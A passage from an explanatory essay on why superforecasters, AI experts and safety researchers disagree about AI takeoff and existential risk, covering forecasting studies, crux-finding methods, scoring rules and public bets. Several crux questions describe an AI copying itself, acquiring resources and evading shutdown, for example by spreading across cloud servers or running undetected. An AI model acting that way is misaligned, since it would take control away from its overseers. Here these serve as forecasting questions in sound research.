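Much of this apparent agreement comes from changing the outcome being forecast. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of bad outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to 1,000 years reduced the ratio to 1.3. People who agree that AI could go badly wrong at some point may therefore still disagree about whether it is likely to kill everyone this century. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also little more than guesses, as many participants said.

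The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

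The groups also trusted different people. Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5 per cent or more. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise to 1 per cent. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates of the danger. That would lower the group's median from 25 to 6 per cent but leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. The researchers think participants mostly treated such changes of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, which is a reasonable way to use other people's opinions.

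The sceptics' indifference is weaker evidence that they distrust safety researchers than it may seem. They already thought these researchers were too worried, so they would hardly be surprised if the researchers became less worried. One sceptic did give distrust as a reason, saying that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". It would be fairer to compare how both groups would react if the other side's experts moved in a direction that neither group expected.

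### What the study tells us about takeoff

The study was about the risk of catastrophe, which depends on much more than how capable AI becomes. Someone can expect superintelligence next year and think it will be safe, or, like Christiano, expect a gradual takeoff and still fear it. But some of the answers are directly relevant to how fast AI will advance and how capable it will become.

The groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas. The median sceptic gave it a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88 per cent. The sceptics' medians were slightly higher on two questions about what AI could do by 2030, one on coding and one on solving new mathematical problems. Most of these sceptics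 therefore did not hold the strong form of the limited-capability view.

The sceptics expected a much longer delay between powerful AI and AI that runs the world than the concerned group did. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, while three sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected many important tasks to keep needing people long after AI could do 95 per cent of them, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to improve more slowly than software, and they saw a 20 per cent chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group. The concerned group thought human-level AI would speed up its own development, and that it could act in the physical world through people and computer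 systems without waiting for robots.

These positions are familiar from the takeoff dispute. Many of the sceptics emphasised bottlenecks and slow adoption, as in the normal-technology view, while the concerned group expected advances in AI to speed up further AI research. They also disagreed sharply about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2 per cent. The sceptics' highest estimate, 11 per cent, was below the concerned group's lowest, 15 per cent.

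However, people who agree about growth might still disagree about danger. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of powerful and therefore dangerous AI. Others thought people could achieve such growth only if they had learned to control AI.

The study's results may not generalise far. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they held strong and opposite opinions, and many of the concerned ones came from the professional network of the project's funder. Prominent academic critics of AI hype might have argued quite differently from superforecasters. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it can't show precisely how much the debate contributed to the small changes. Participants also predicted their own reactions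 poorly. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but several lowered those estimates when policymakers began to pay attention.

The study is also old by the standards of AI. It took place in 2023, when GPT-4 had just come out and nobody could yet watch AI agents do much of the work in an AI laboratory. The same people might disagree less now, or they might have found new ways to explain the evidence. Eight weeks of careful argument was not enough to bring them together then, but later evidence still could.

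### What people argue about in public

Researchers can also study the dispute by analysing what people have already said. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and since revised, used language models to break down arguments about AI from almost eight years of Lex Fridman podcast transcripts, up to March 2026. The podcast's guests include many well-known researchers and executives. The models extracted each speaker's conclusions and supporting premises, including some left unstated, and classified every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

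The models then compared over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found a real contradiction in 82 per cent of them. For each contradiction, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises | Share of root disagreements |
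|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. In one example, the paper compares LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. One root of their disagreement is takeoff speed, meaning whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. In the models' analysis, settling this question would also settle four of their other disagreements. They also disagree about whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one.

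The debate about jobs was even more clearly about the future. Almost half of its root disagreements were about forecasts, mainly because the two sides disagreed about whether AI will follow the historical pattern of new technology destroying some jobs and creating others. This is similar to the argument between people with the normal-technology view and those who expect a break with history.

Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's study also found little sign of a moral conflict. The agreement between two such different methods is encouraging, but podcast guests usually have no reason to explain their values. The models labelled 42.5 per cent of the speakers' value judgements as unstated, and may have missed others. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objections to 196. This is good evidence that the models accurately summarised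 what people said, but people's stated reasons can differ from the ones that persuaded them.

A survey of experts supports a simpler explanation, that many have never studied the arguments. For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

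Reading about AI safety wouldn't necessarily make the others worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and some people may know an idea without recognising its name. The Institute's sceptics spent weeks on these arguments and remained sceptical. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the disagreement among AI experts, but it can't explain much of the disagreement between people who have debated the subject for years.

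### Why the disagreement lasts

Different causal models seem to best explain where the arguments diverge. The podcast analysis found this directly, and it fits the 2025 workshop, where participants considered the same automation of AI research and imagined an explosion, a fizzle or a bottleneck. But this doesn't explain why one person finds the explosion model plausible and another the bottleneck model, when neither has decisive evidence.

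Different starting assumptions probably explain part of the lack of convergence. The Institute's participants described theirs openly when they chose either slow historical change or the extinction of other species as the best comparison. These assumptions led to very different estimates. By Bayes' rule, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent would only reach 20 per cent after seeing evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Two months of discussion can provide arguments, and perhaps make old evidence clearer, but it rarely provides new evidence of that strength. Seen this way, the participants' continued disagreement is not very surprising, and it doesn't show that anyone was being stubborn.

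An opponent's estimate is useful evidence only to someone who respects the opponent's judgement. The sceptics gave the concerned group's high numbers very little weight, and the concerned group didn't give much more to the sceptics' low ones. Each group thought the other reasoned badly about this kind of question. That made it rational to discount the other group's conclusions, but it also made it hard for each group to discover its own mistakes.

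Incentives are harder to assess, and both sides have them. AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect rapid progress, while safety organisations depend on donors who fear it. Professional sceptics have readers who enjoy criticism of hype, and superforecasters built their reputations mostly on short-term questions, where predicting little change usually works well. None of the studies measured how much these incentives matter. They can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues found wide disagreement even within single organisations, where people share many of the same incentives.

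People may follow their group because they trust their peers to have good information, because it is unpleasant to be the only one who disagrees, or both. Rosenberg and colleagues think information is the more likely reason but hope to separate the two in future work. Researchers could tell some participants only that respected peers had changed their minds, and give others the peers' new evidence without saying who had found it persuasive. If the evidence changed people's minds just as much without the names, social pressure would be a poor explanation.

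## Finding the questions whose answers would change minds

People who disagree about takeoff can argue about hundreds of questions, and answering most of them wouldn't change either side's mind. It would help to know in advance which answers would matter.

### Double crux

The simplest way to find these questions is a conversation called double crux. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning, and Duncan Sabien published a description of it in 2017. Two people look for a claim that one of them believes and the other doesn't. The claim is a crux for both if whichever of them turned out to be wrong about it would also change their mind about the larger question.

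Suppose John expects a fast takeoff and Mary doesn't. They begin by making the dispute specific, for example by asking whether AI companies will make three years of progress in a single year before 2030. Each then lists the beliefs their answer depends on. John writes that AI will soon do whole research projects without help. Mary asks herself whether she would expect a fast takeoff if that were true. She wouldn't, because the AIs would still have to wait for chips. John's belief is therefore a crux for him but not for her.

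Mary's list includes the claim that a company with ten times as many researchers but no extra chips would hardly progress any faster. John would give up his forecast if he came to believe this, and Mary would give up hers if she came to believe it was false. They can now argue about chips, where evidence is easier to find, instead of takeoff. The experiments on research teams that economists have proposed would provide direct evidence about this claim. If the claim is still too vague to settle, they can repeat the procedure to look for a crux beneath it.

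The search for a crux doesn't always succeed. Someone whose view rests on many separate reasons may have no crux, since losing any one reason would barely change it. John and Mary may also misjudge how they would react to an answer, and "I would change my mind" could mean moving from 60 per cent to 5 or only to 50.

### How much one answer is worth to one person

In their 2023 study of AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues replaced such statements with probabilities. The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. With the participants, they collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts. Participants spent about an hour each on four more questions. Nearly all the crux questions had a deadline of 2030.

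For each possible crux, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, written P(crux), and their probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers could then work out the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, because a person's current estimate has to be the weighted average of the two:

current estimate = P(crux) × estimate if yes + (1 − P(crux)) × estimate if no

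In one example, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate will rise to 28 per cent if it does, and must therefore fall to 15.7 per cent if it doesn't.

The value of information is how far the answer is expected to move one person's belief. To measure the distance between a new estimate p and an old estimate q, the researchers used a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

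D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero if the estimate doesn't change, and it gives changes in very small probabilities more weight than simple subtraction would. The value of information is the average distance over the two answers:

value of information = P(crux) × D(estimate if yes, current estimate) + (1 − P(crux)) × D(estimate if no, current estimate)

With logarithms to base 10, the question about copying and shutdown is worth 0.0045 to the woman in the example. That number means little by itself, so the researchers compared it with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is 0.217 for her. The question is worth about 2 per cent as much.

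A question scores well only if its answer is uncertain and would matter. The median sceptic in the study would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But sceptics thought this so unlikely that the question had almost no value of information for them. More generally, someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can't consistently give more than a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 1 per cent, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1 per cent.

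Each participant's single best question was typically worth about 5 per cent as much as perfect foresight to a concerned participant and almost 10 per cent as much to a sceptic. The researchers illustrated these figures with two examples, in which each participant gave a yes a 20 per cent chance. A concerned participant who started at 25 per cent would fall to 6.2 per cent if the answer was yes and rise to 29.7 per cent if it was no. A sceptic who started at 1 per cent would rise to 3.37 per cent if the answer was yes and fall to 0.41 per cent if it was no.

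### Why an informative question may not narrow the gap

The researchers meant these as two separate questions, one for each kind of person. But suppose they were the same question, so that both people were waiting for one answer that mattered a good deal to each of them. If the answer is yes, the gap between them shrinks from 24 percentage points to less than 3. That looks like an excellent crux. But if the answer is no, which both think four times as likely, the gap grows to more than 29 points. On average:

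0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24.0

So they should expect to disagree exactly as much afterwards as they do now.

The same thing happens with any numbers. Call the concerned person's estimate a and the sceptic's b, with a₁ and b₁ for their estimates after a yes and a₀ and b₀ for those after a no. If both give a yes the probability q, then:

expected gap = q × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q) × (a₀ − b₀) = a − b

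The last step follows because each person's current estimate is the average of their two possible future ones. If the concerned person's estimate would stay above the sceptic's whatever the answer, the expected disagreement equals the present disagreement. If one of the answers would put the sceptic's estimate higher, the expected disagreement is larger than the present one. So two people who agree on the probability of a yes can't expect the answer to bring them closer together, however much each of them would learn from it.

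The study's own measure of disagreement gives an even less encouraging result. Rosenberg and colleagues defined the value of discrimination as how far the answer to a question is expected to narrow the gap between two people's beliefs. They measured the gap by asking what each person would gain, in forecasting score, by switching to the other's estimate if the other was right:

disagreement = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

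value of discrimination = disagreement now − (w × disagreement if yes + (1 − w) × disagreement if no)

Here w is the probability of a yes obtained by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. In the example w is 20 per cent, and the expected disagreement rises by about 30 per cent. Most of the rise comes from a no, the likelier answer, which cuts the sceptic's estimate by more than half and raises the concerned person's. When two people agree on P(crux), the value of discrimination can never be positive. Each person's current estimate is the average of their estimates after a yes and after a no, and because this measure of disagreement is convex, the expected disagreement after the answer is never smaller than the current one.

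People can expect to converge only if they disagree about the answer. Suppose the concerned person gives a yes the probability qₐ and the sceptic gives it q_b. The sceptic should then expect this gap, as long as the two don't swap places:

gap the sceptic expects = (a − b) − (qₐ − q_b) × (a₁ − a₀)

If the concerned person thinks a yes answer is more likely than the sceptic does, and would be more worried by it, the sceptic expects their disagreement to shrink. The sceptic thinks the answer will probably be no, and that the concerned person will then have to become less worried.

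The study includes an example of a nearly perfect crux. One person puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and another puts it at 40. Both would raise their estimate to 90 per cent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and lower it to below 1 per cent if it didn't. They differ only because the first gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and the second gives it 44. They will almost agree once they know whether it happened, and the question has 99 per cent of the highest possible value of discrimination. John and Mary's claim about chips is a similar crux, because they agree on what it would mean for takeoff but disagree about whether it is true.

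A question with no value of discrimination can still be worth answering. The answer would leave both people better informed, and in the example with the 24-point gap, it has a one-in-five chance of nearly ending their dispute.

### The best shared crux of 2023

Few of the study's questions came close to the ideal. The table shows seven of them, with the median chance of a yes in each group and the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

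| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% less |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 1.6% less |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold in a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% less |
| The US economy grows by at least 4 per cent a year on average until 2030 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% less |
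| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 1.6% more |
| The world economy grows by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 5.3% more |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the danger | 20% | 3% | 10.3% more |

Disagreement about the answer to a question is not enough for that answer to change minds. The two groups disagreed more about the likelihood of very fast economic growth than about anything else in the table, but they had no common view of what such growth would mean. Participants in both groups forecast that their views would hardly change if an AI solved one of the mathematical problems.

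The best shared crux was whether METR, or a group with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". This question, counting two slightly different versions together, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next-best question was best for only seven pairs.

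The figure of about 5 per cent comes from a pair whom the researchers called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael put it at 22.9. Yael gave the crux a 31.5 per cent chance of happening. If it happened, Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5 per cent, and if it didn't, the estimate would fall to 19.4. Blake gave the crux a 15 per cent chance, and Blake's estimate would barely change either way. The researchers reported that the pair's expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35 per cent. But that percentage is measured on their logarithmic scale, and in plain percentage points the gap falls a little less, to about 21.7.

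Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of the crux one uses. With Blake's forecast of 15 per cent, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because Yael will probably have to lower her estimate. With Yael's forecast of 31.5 per cent, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own estimate to fall on average and doesn't expect Blake's to move much.

Most of the convergence between the groups would also come from evaluators finding no such abilities by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would then fall from 25 per cent to just under 23, because years of progress would have passed without the abilities appearing. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, but the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely.

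The wording of the question is a more basic problem. One reader of the study asked what counted as avoiding deactivation. It could mean renting servers from several cloud companies, so that other copies of the AI could replace any that someone switched off. It could also mean breaking into secure private computing centres and running there undetected, which is much harder. Under the written rules, whichever group did the evaluation would set the standard. A concerned participant complained that his forecast varied "massively" with what would count as resisting shutdown, and a sceptic noted that a model might have all three abilities in a very weak form.

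Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledged that participants may imagine different events when they suppose that the answer to a crux is yes. A person who already thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic imagines a model that barely meets the written criteria. The convergence calculated from their conditional forecasts might then never happen. Convergence may also be larger than calculated if several surprising answers arrive together, because participants gave forecasts for one crux at a time.

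### The 2025 pilot on acceleration

Most of these questions addressed the dispute about takeoff only indirectly, since catastrophe is a largely separate issue. In August 2025 METR reported a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked directly about the pace of AI progress. The participants were eight people with experience forecasting AI, whom the researchers called experts, and ten superforecasters.

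The researchers defined acceleration in terms of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for any given performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take four months.

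This definition requires a way to tell when two very different models perform equally well. Earlier researchers often compared how well models predict text, but that misses much of what companies now achieve through further training after a model has learned from text. The pilot instead relied on an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Participants' explanations suggested that some still understood the terms differently.

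The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 per cent. The researchers then asked how likely it would be if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. With that condition, the median was 20.5 per cent for experts and 18 per cent for superforecasters. METR concluded that observing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement.

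The two groups would move closer only if AI turns out to be able to do the projects. The experts hardly moved, so nearly all the convergence came from the superforecasters, who raised their estimates on the assumption that AI succeeds and must lower them if it fails. As a rough illustration, suppose that each group's median is one person's forecast and that both groups give AI a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. If AI fails, the superforecasters would fall to 5.5 per cent while the experts stay at about 20, and the gap would grow from 12 points to more than 14. The expected gap, averaged over success and failure, would still be 12 points. The groups could expect to converge if the experts thought success more likely than the superforecasters did, which is plausible, but the two conditional forecasts don't show it.

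Even so, the month-long project is one of the more promising cruxes for takeoff. Both groups gave similar forecasts of what would follow if AI succeeded, and people can try to run the test instead of waiting for a catastrophe or an economic boom. It also did better than two alternatives. Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that by 2027. One participant added that developers would end up training their models for a fixed set of tasks, even if they didn't intend to. A consensus among specialists that AI could replace human researchers would divide the groups further, because the experts would then think acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

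The pilot found no comparable crux for the effects on society. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions for scenarios in which progress accelerated threefold or even tenfold, but they remained far apart. For example, if an expert's estimate doubled from 18 to 36 per cent and a superforecaster's from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the gap between them would double too.

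The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and thought physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent such extreme effects either way. This is the old dispute about whether rapid progress in the laboratory soon transforms the rest of the world. A test of AI research can narrow the disagreement about acceleration but do little to resolve this one.

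With only 18 participants, a few different answers could easily change these medians. The experts were mostly AI forecasters rather than a representative sample of AI researchers, and on several questions individual answers differed by a factor of thousands or more. The near-agreement between 20.5 and 18 per cent is best treated as a reason to repeat the survey with more people.

### Asking language models for cruxes

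Groups of experts take weeks to produce a few dozen questions, so researchers have started to ask whether language models can write them faster. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events and the prices can be read as probabilities. Each model saw up to ten recent news articles and proposed one question whose answer should become known within 30 days. Another model then determined when the answer became known. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after, using the same divergence as the 2023 study.

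The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market at 50 per cent moving by about 7 percentage points. Choosing the moment at random scored 0.007 bits, or about 5 points, and choosing the best moment with hindsight scored 0.129 bits, or about 21 points. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Scores closely tracked the models' general ability, so newer models may do better. However, the market may also have been reacting to other news that arrived on the same day.

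A question's exact wording can matter a lot. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, for example, people bet on whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The police arrested two men on 25 October, and the market price moved sharply, which gave the question about arrests a score of 0.135 bits. Formal charges followed four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and the stricter question scored 0.002 bits.

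A market price combines many people's beliefs into one number, so Dai and colleagues measured the value of information rather than the value of discrimination. A model could do well on their test and still be bad at finding what divides Kokotajlo from Narayanan.

In October 2026, Reber, Reber and colleagues came closer to studying disagreement in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had a small OpenAI model forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, using the same set of scouting reports each time. They also gave the model all the reports but none of the forecasts, and asked it to predict which uncertain facts the forecasts would differ on. Separately, the model compared the finished forecasts in pairs and listed the facts on which they differed.

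The researchers then grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Only 13.4 per cent did, whereas randomly reshuffling the labels "predicted" and "actual" would have produced 39.2 per cent. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but two of its forecasts disagreed about how often one of the teams had won the ball from an earlier opponent. The model had seen all the reports that the forecasts were based on, so lack of information can't explain the failure. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of 15 events from Metaculus and with three other families of models.

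The model predicted the cruxes better after reading one finished forecast than after reading none, but it still missed many of them in the basketball games. But the comparison counts every crux equally, so the model might have missed mainly unimportant ones. Reber and colleagues haven't tested whether the gap would remain if they weighted each crux by its value of information.

The study tested only language models, and people may be better at naming their own cruxes. If they aren't, Kokotajlo and Narayanan might do better to each write a full forecast first. Someone could then compare the forecasts, list the factual questions they disagree on, and ask both for the probabilities needed to calculate each question's value of discrimination.

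## Bets and scored forecasts

Two people who give different probabilities for the same question can publish them and wait for the answer. They have already fixed the question's wording, so they can't reinterpret it later as they could in an ordinary argument. Whoever was further from the truth loses money or reputation. The forecasts stay on record, so people who can't follow an argument about chips and research effort can still see who was closer.

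### How to score a probability

Someone who gives an event an 8 per cent chance is not simply wrong if it happens, since about one in 12 such events should happen. A scoring rule grades forecasters by how much probability they gave to the actual outcome. One common rule is the logarithmic score:

score = log₂(probability given to what actually happened)

Scores range from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to minus infinity, for one who gave the outcome no chance. They are measured in bits, and a one-bit lead means that the leader gave the outcome twice as much probability as the other forecaster. By Bayes' rule, an observer who started with equal trust in both forecasters' views should now favour the leader's by odds of 2 to 1.

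The rule also gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 16 per cent chance and says so, she can expect an average score of −0.63. Overstating the chance as 50 per cent would lower that to −1, and understating it as 1 per cent would lower it to −1.08. An ordinary bet reveals less, because accepting it shows only whether her probability is above or below the one implied by the odds.

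### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate in 2021 led to one question they could score. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six very hard problems. In 2022 Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent. They staked no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit", which he counted in bits:

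if an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

if no AI does: log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits for Christiano

Yudkowsky stood to gain more than Christiano because both thought a gold medal unlikely. Each could also expect to gain on average by his own probabilities, Yudkowsky by 0.05 bits and Christiano by 0.04. They would need about a hundred independent bets like this before either could expect a lead of 20 to 1. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16 per cent. At 30 per cent, he would have gained 1.9 bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.4 if none did.

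In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered, and that the olympiad's own graders certified its result. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), traders on prediction markets had thought a gold medal unlikely that year. A commenter under Christiano's post later wrote that a Manifold market on the wager had resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky won the bit at stake.

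Christiano had also written in advance that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. If his forecasts were consistent, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff to about 28 per cent. He said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. This is roughly what happened, since neither model solved problem six, which usually counted as the hardest under his rules. He had given an AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, and these two results did not contradict that forecast.

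Even the full change would have left him undecided about takeoff, and he gave several reasons why the bet tested so little. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, so he was mostly testing his intuition about an unfamiliar field. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in it, so a sudden jump there would not refute his view that progress is smooth where many people compete.

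Yudkowsky stressed in the comments that he and Christiano had reached this question only after he named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included Christiano's four-year doubling of world output and a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano offered a bet on fast economic growth, but he admitted that Yudkowsky had little chance of winning it before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

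Other readers doubted that the winner deserved even one bit. One would have raised Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's by a factor of 1.05 instead of 2, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed, and said it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way. Another reader thought that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16 per cent. If so, the result also supports many people who don't share Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff. After the market settled, one commenter admitted having lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.

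### The tournament of 2022

A tournament can score many people on many questions at once. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose disappointing debates led to the 2023 study of AI risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The Institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they had a motive to persuade each other with good arguments.

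80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Waiting for the outcome could do little to settle this disagreement. If humanity survives until 2100, the superforecasters will outscore the experts by only 0.04 bits on the logarithmic score. If AI causes human extinction before then, the experts will outscore the superforecasters by 3 bits, but no one will be alive to compare their forecasts.

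The short-run questions were more useful. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on four AI tests, with the difference converted into bits.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead |
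|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

Christiano lost the olympiad bet, but his forecast was about as good as the average expert's and much better than the average superforecaster's. Over the four questions, the experts lead the superforecasters by 6 bits, or about 65 to 1. This lead is less impressive than it would be if the questions were independent, because one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, could explain all four results.

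Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

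Individual participants in both groups did no better than two simple computer programs, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended current trends. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which gave cautious rules an advantage. Combining forecasts helped a good deal. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual forecast and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

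The Institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to how worried they were about long-term risks to humanity, and found correlations close to zero for all the risks. We can't learn much about takeoff from this, because most of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI, and the groups differed so little in accuracy that a weak relationship would have been hard to detect. On the AI questions alone, the experts were more accurate and more worried than the superforecasters. But this compares only two groups on one surprising development, and it doesn't show that worry made anyone a better forecaster.

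Experts now seem to be making a similar mistake. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly every month. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. These short-run errors are a reason to suspect that the panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is too late. They don't prove it, because experts who underestimate benchmark progress could still be right that high scores are a long way from AGI.

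### Predictions that were too fast

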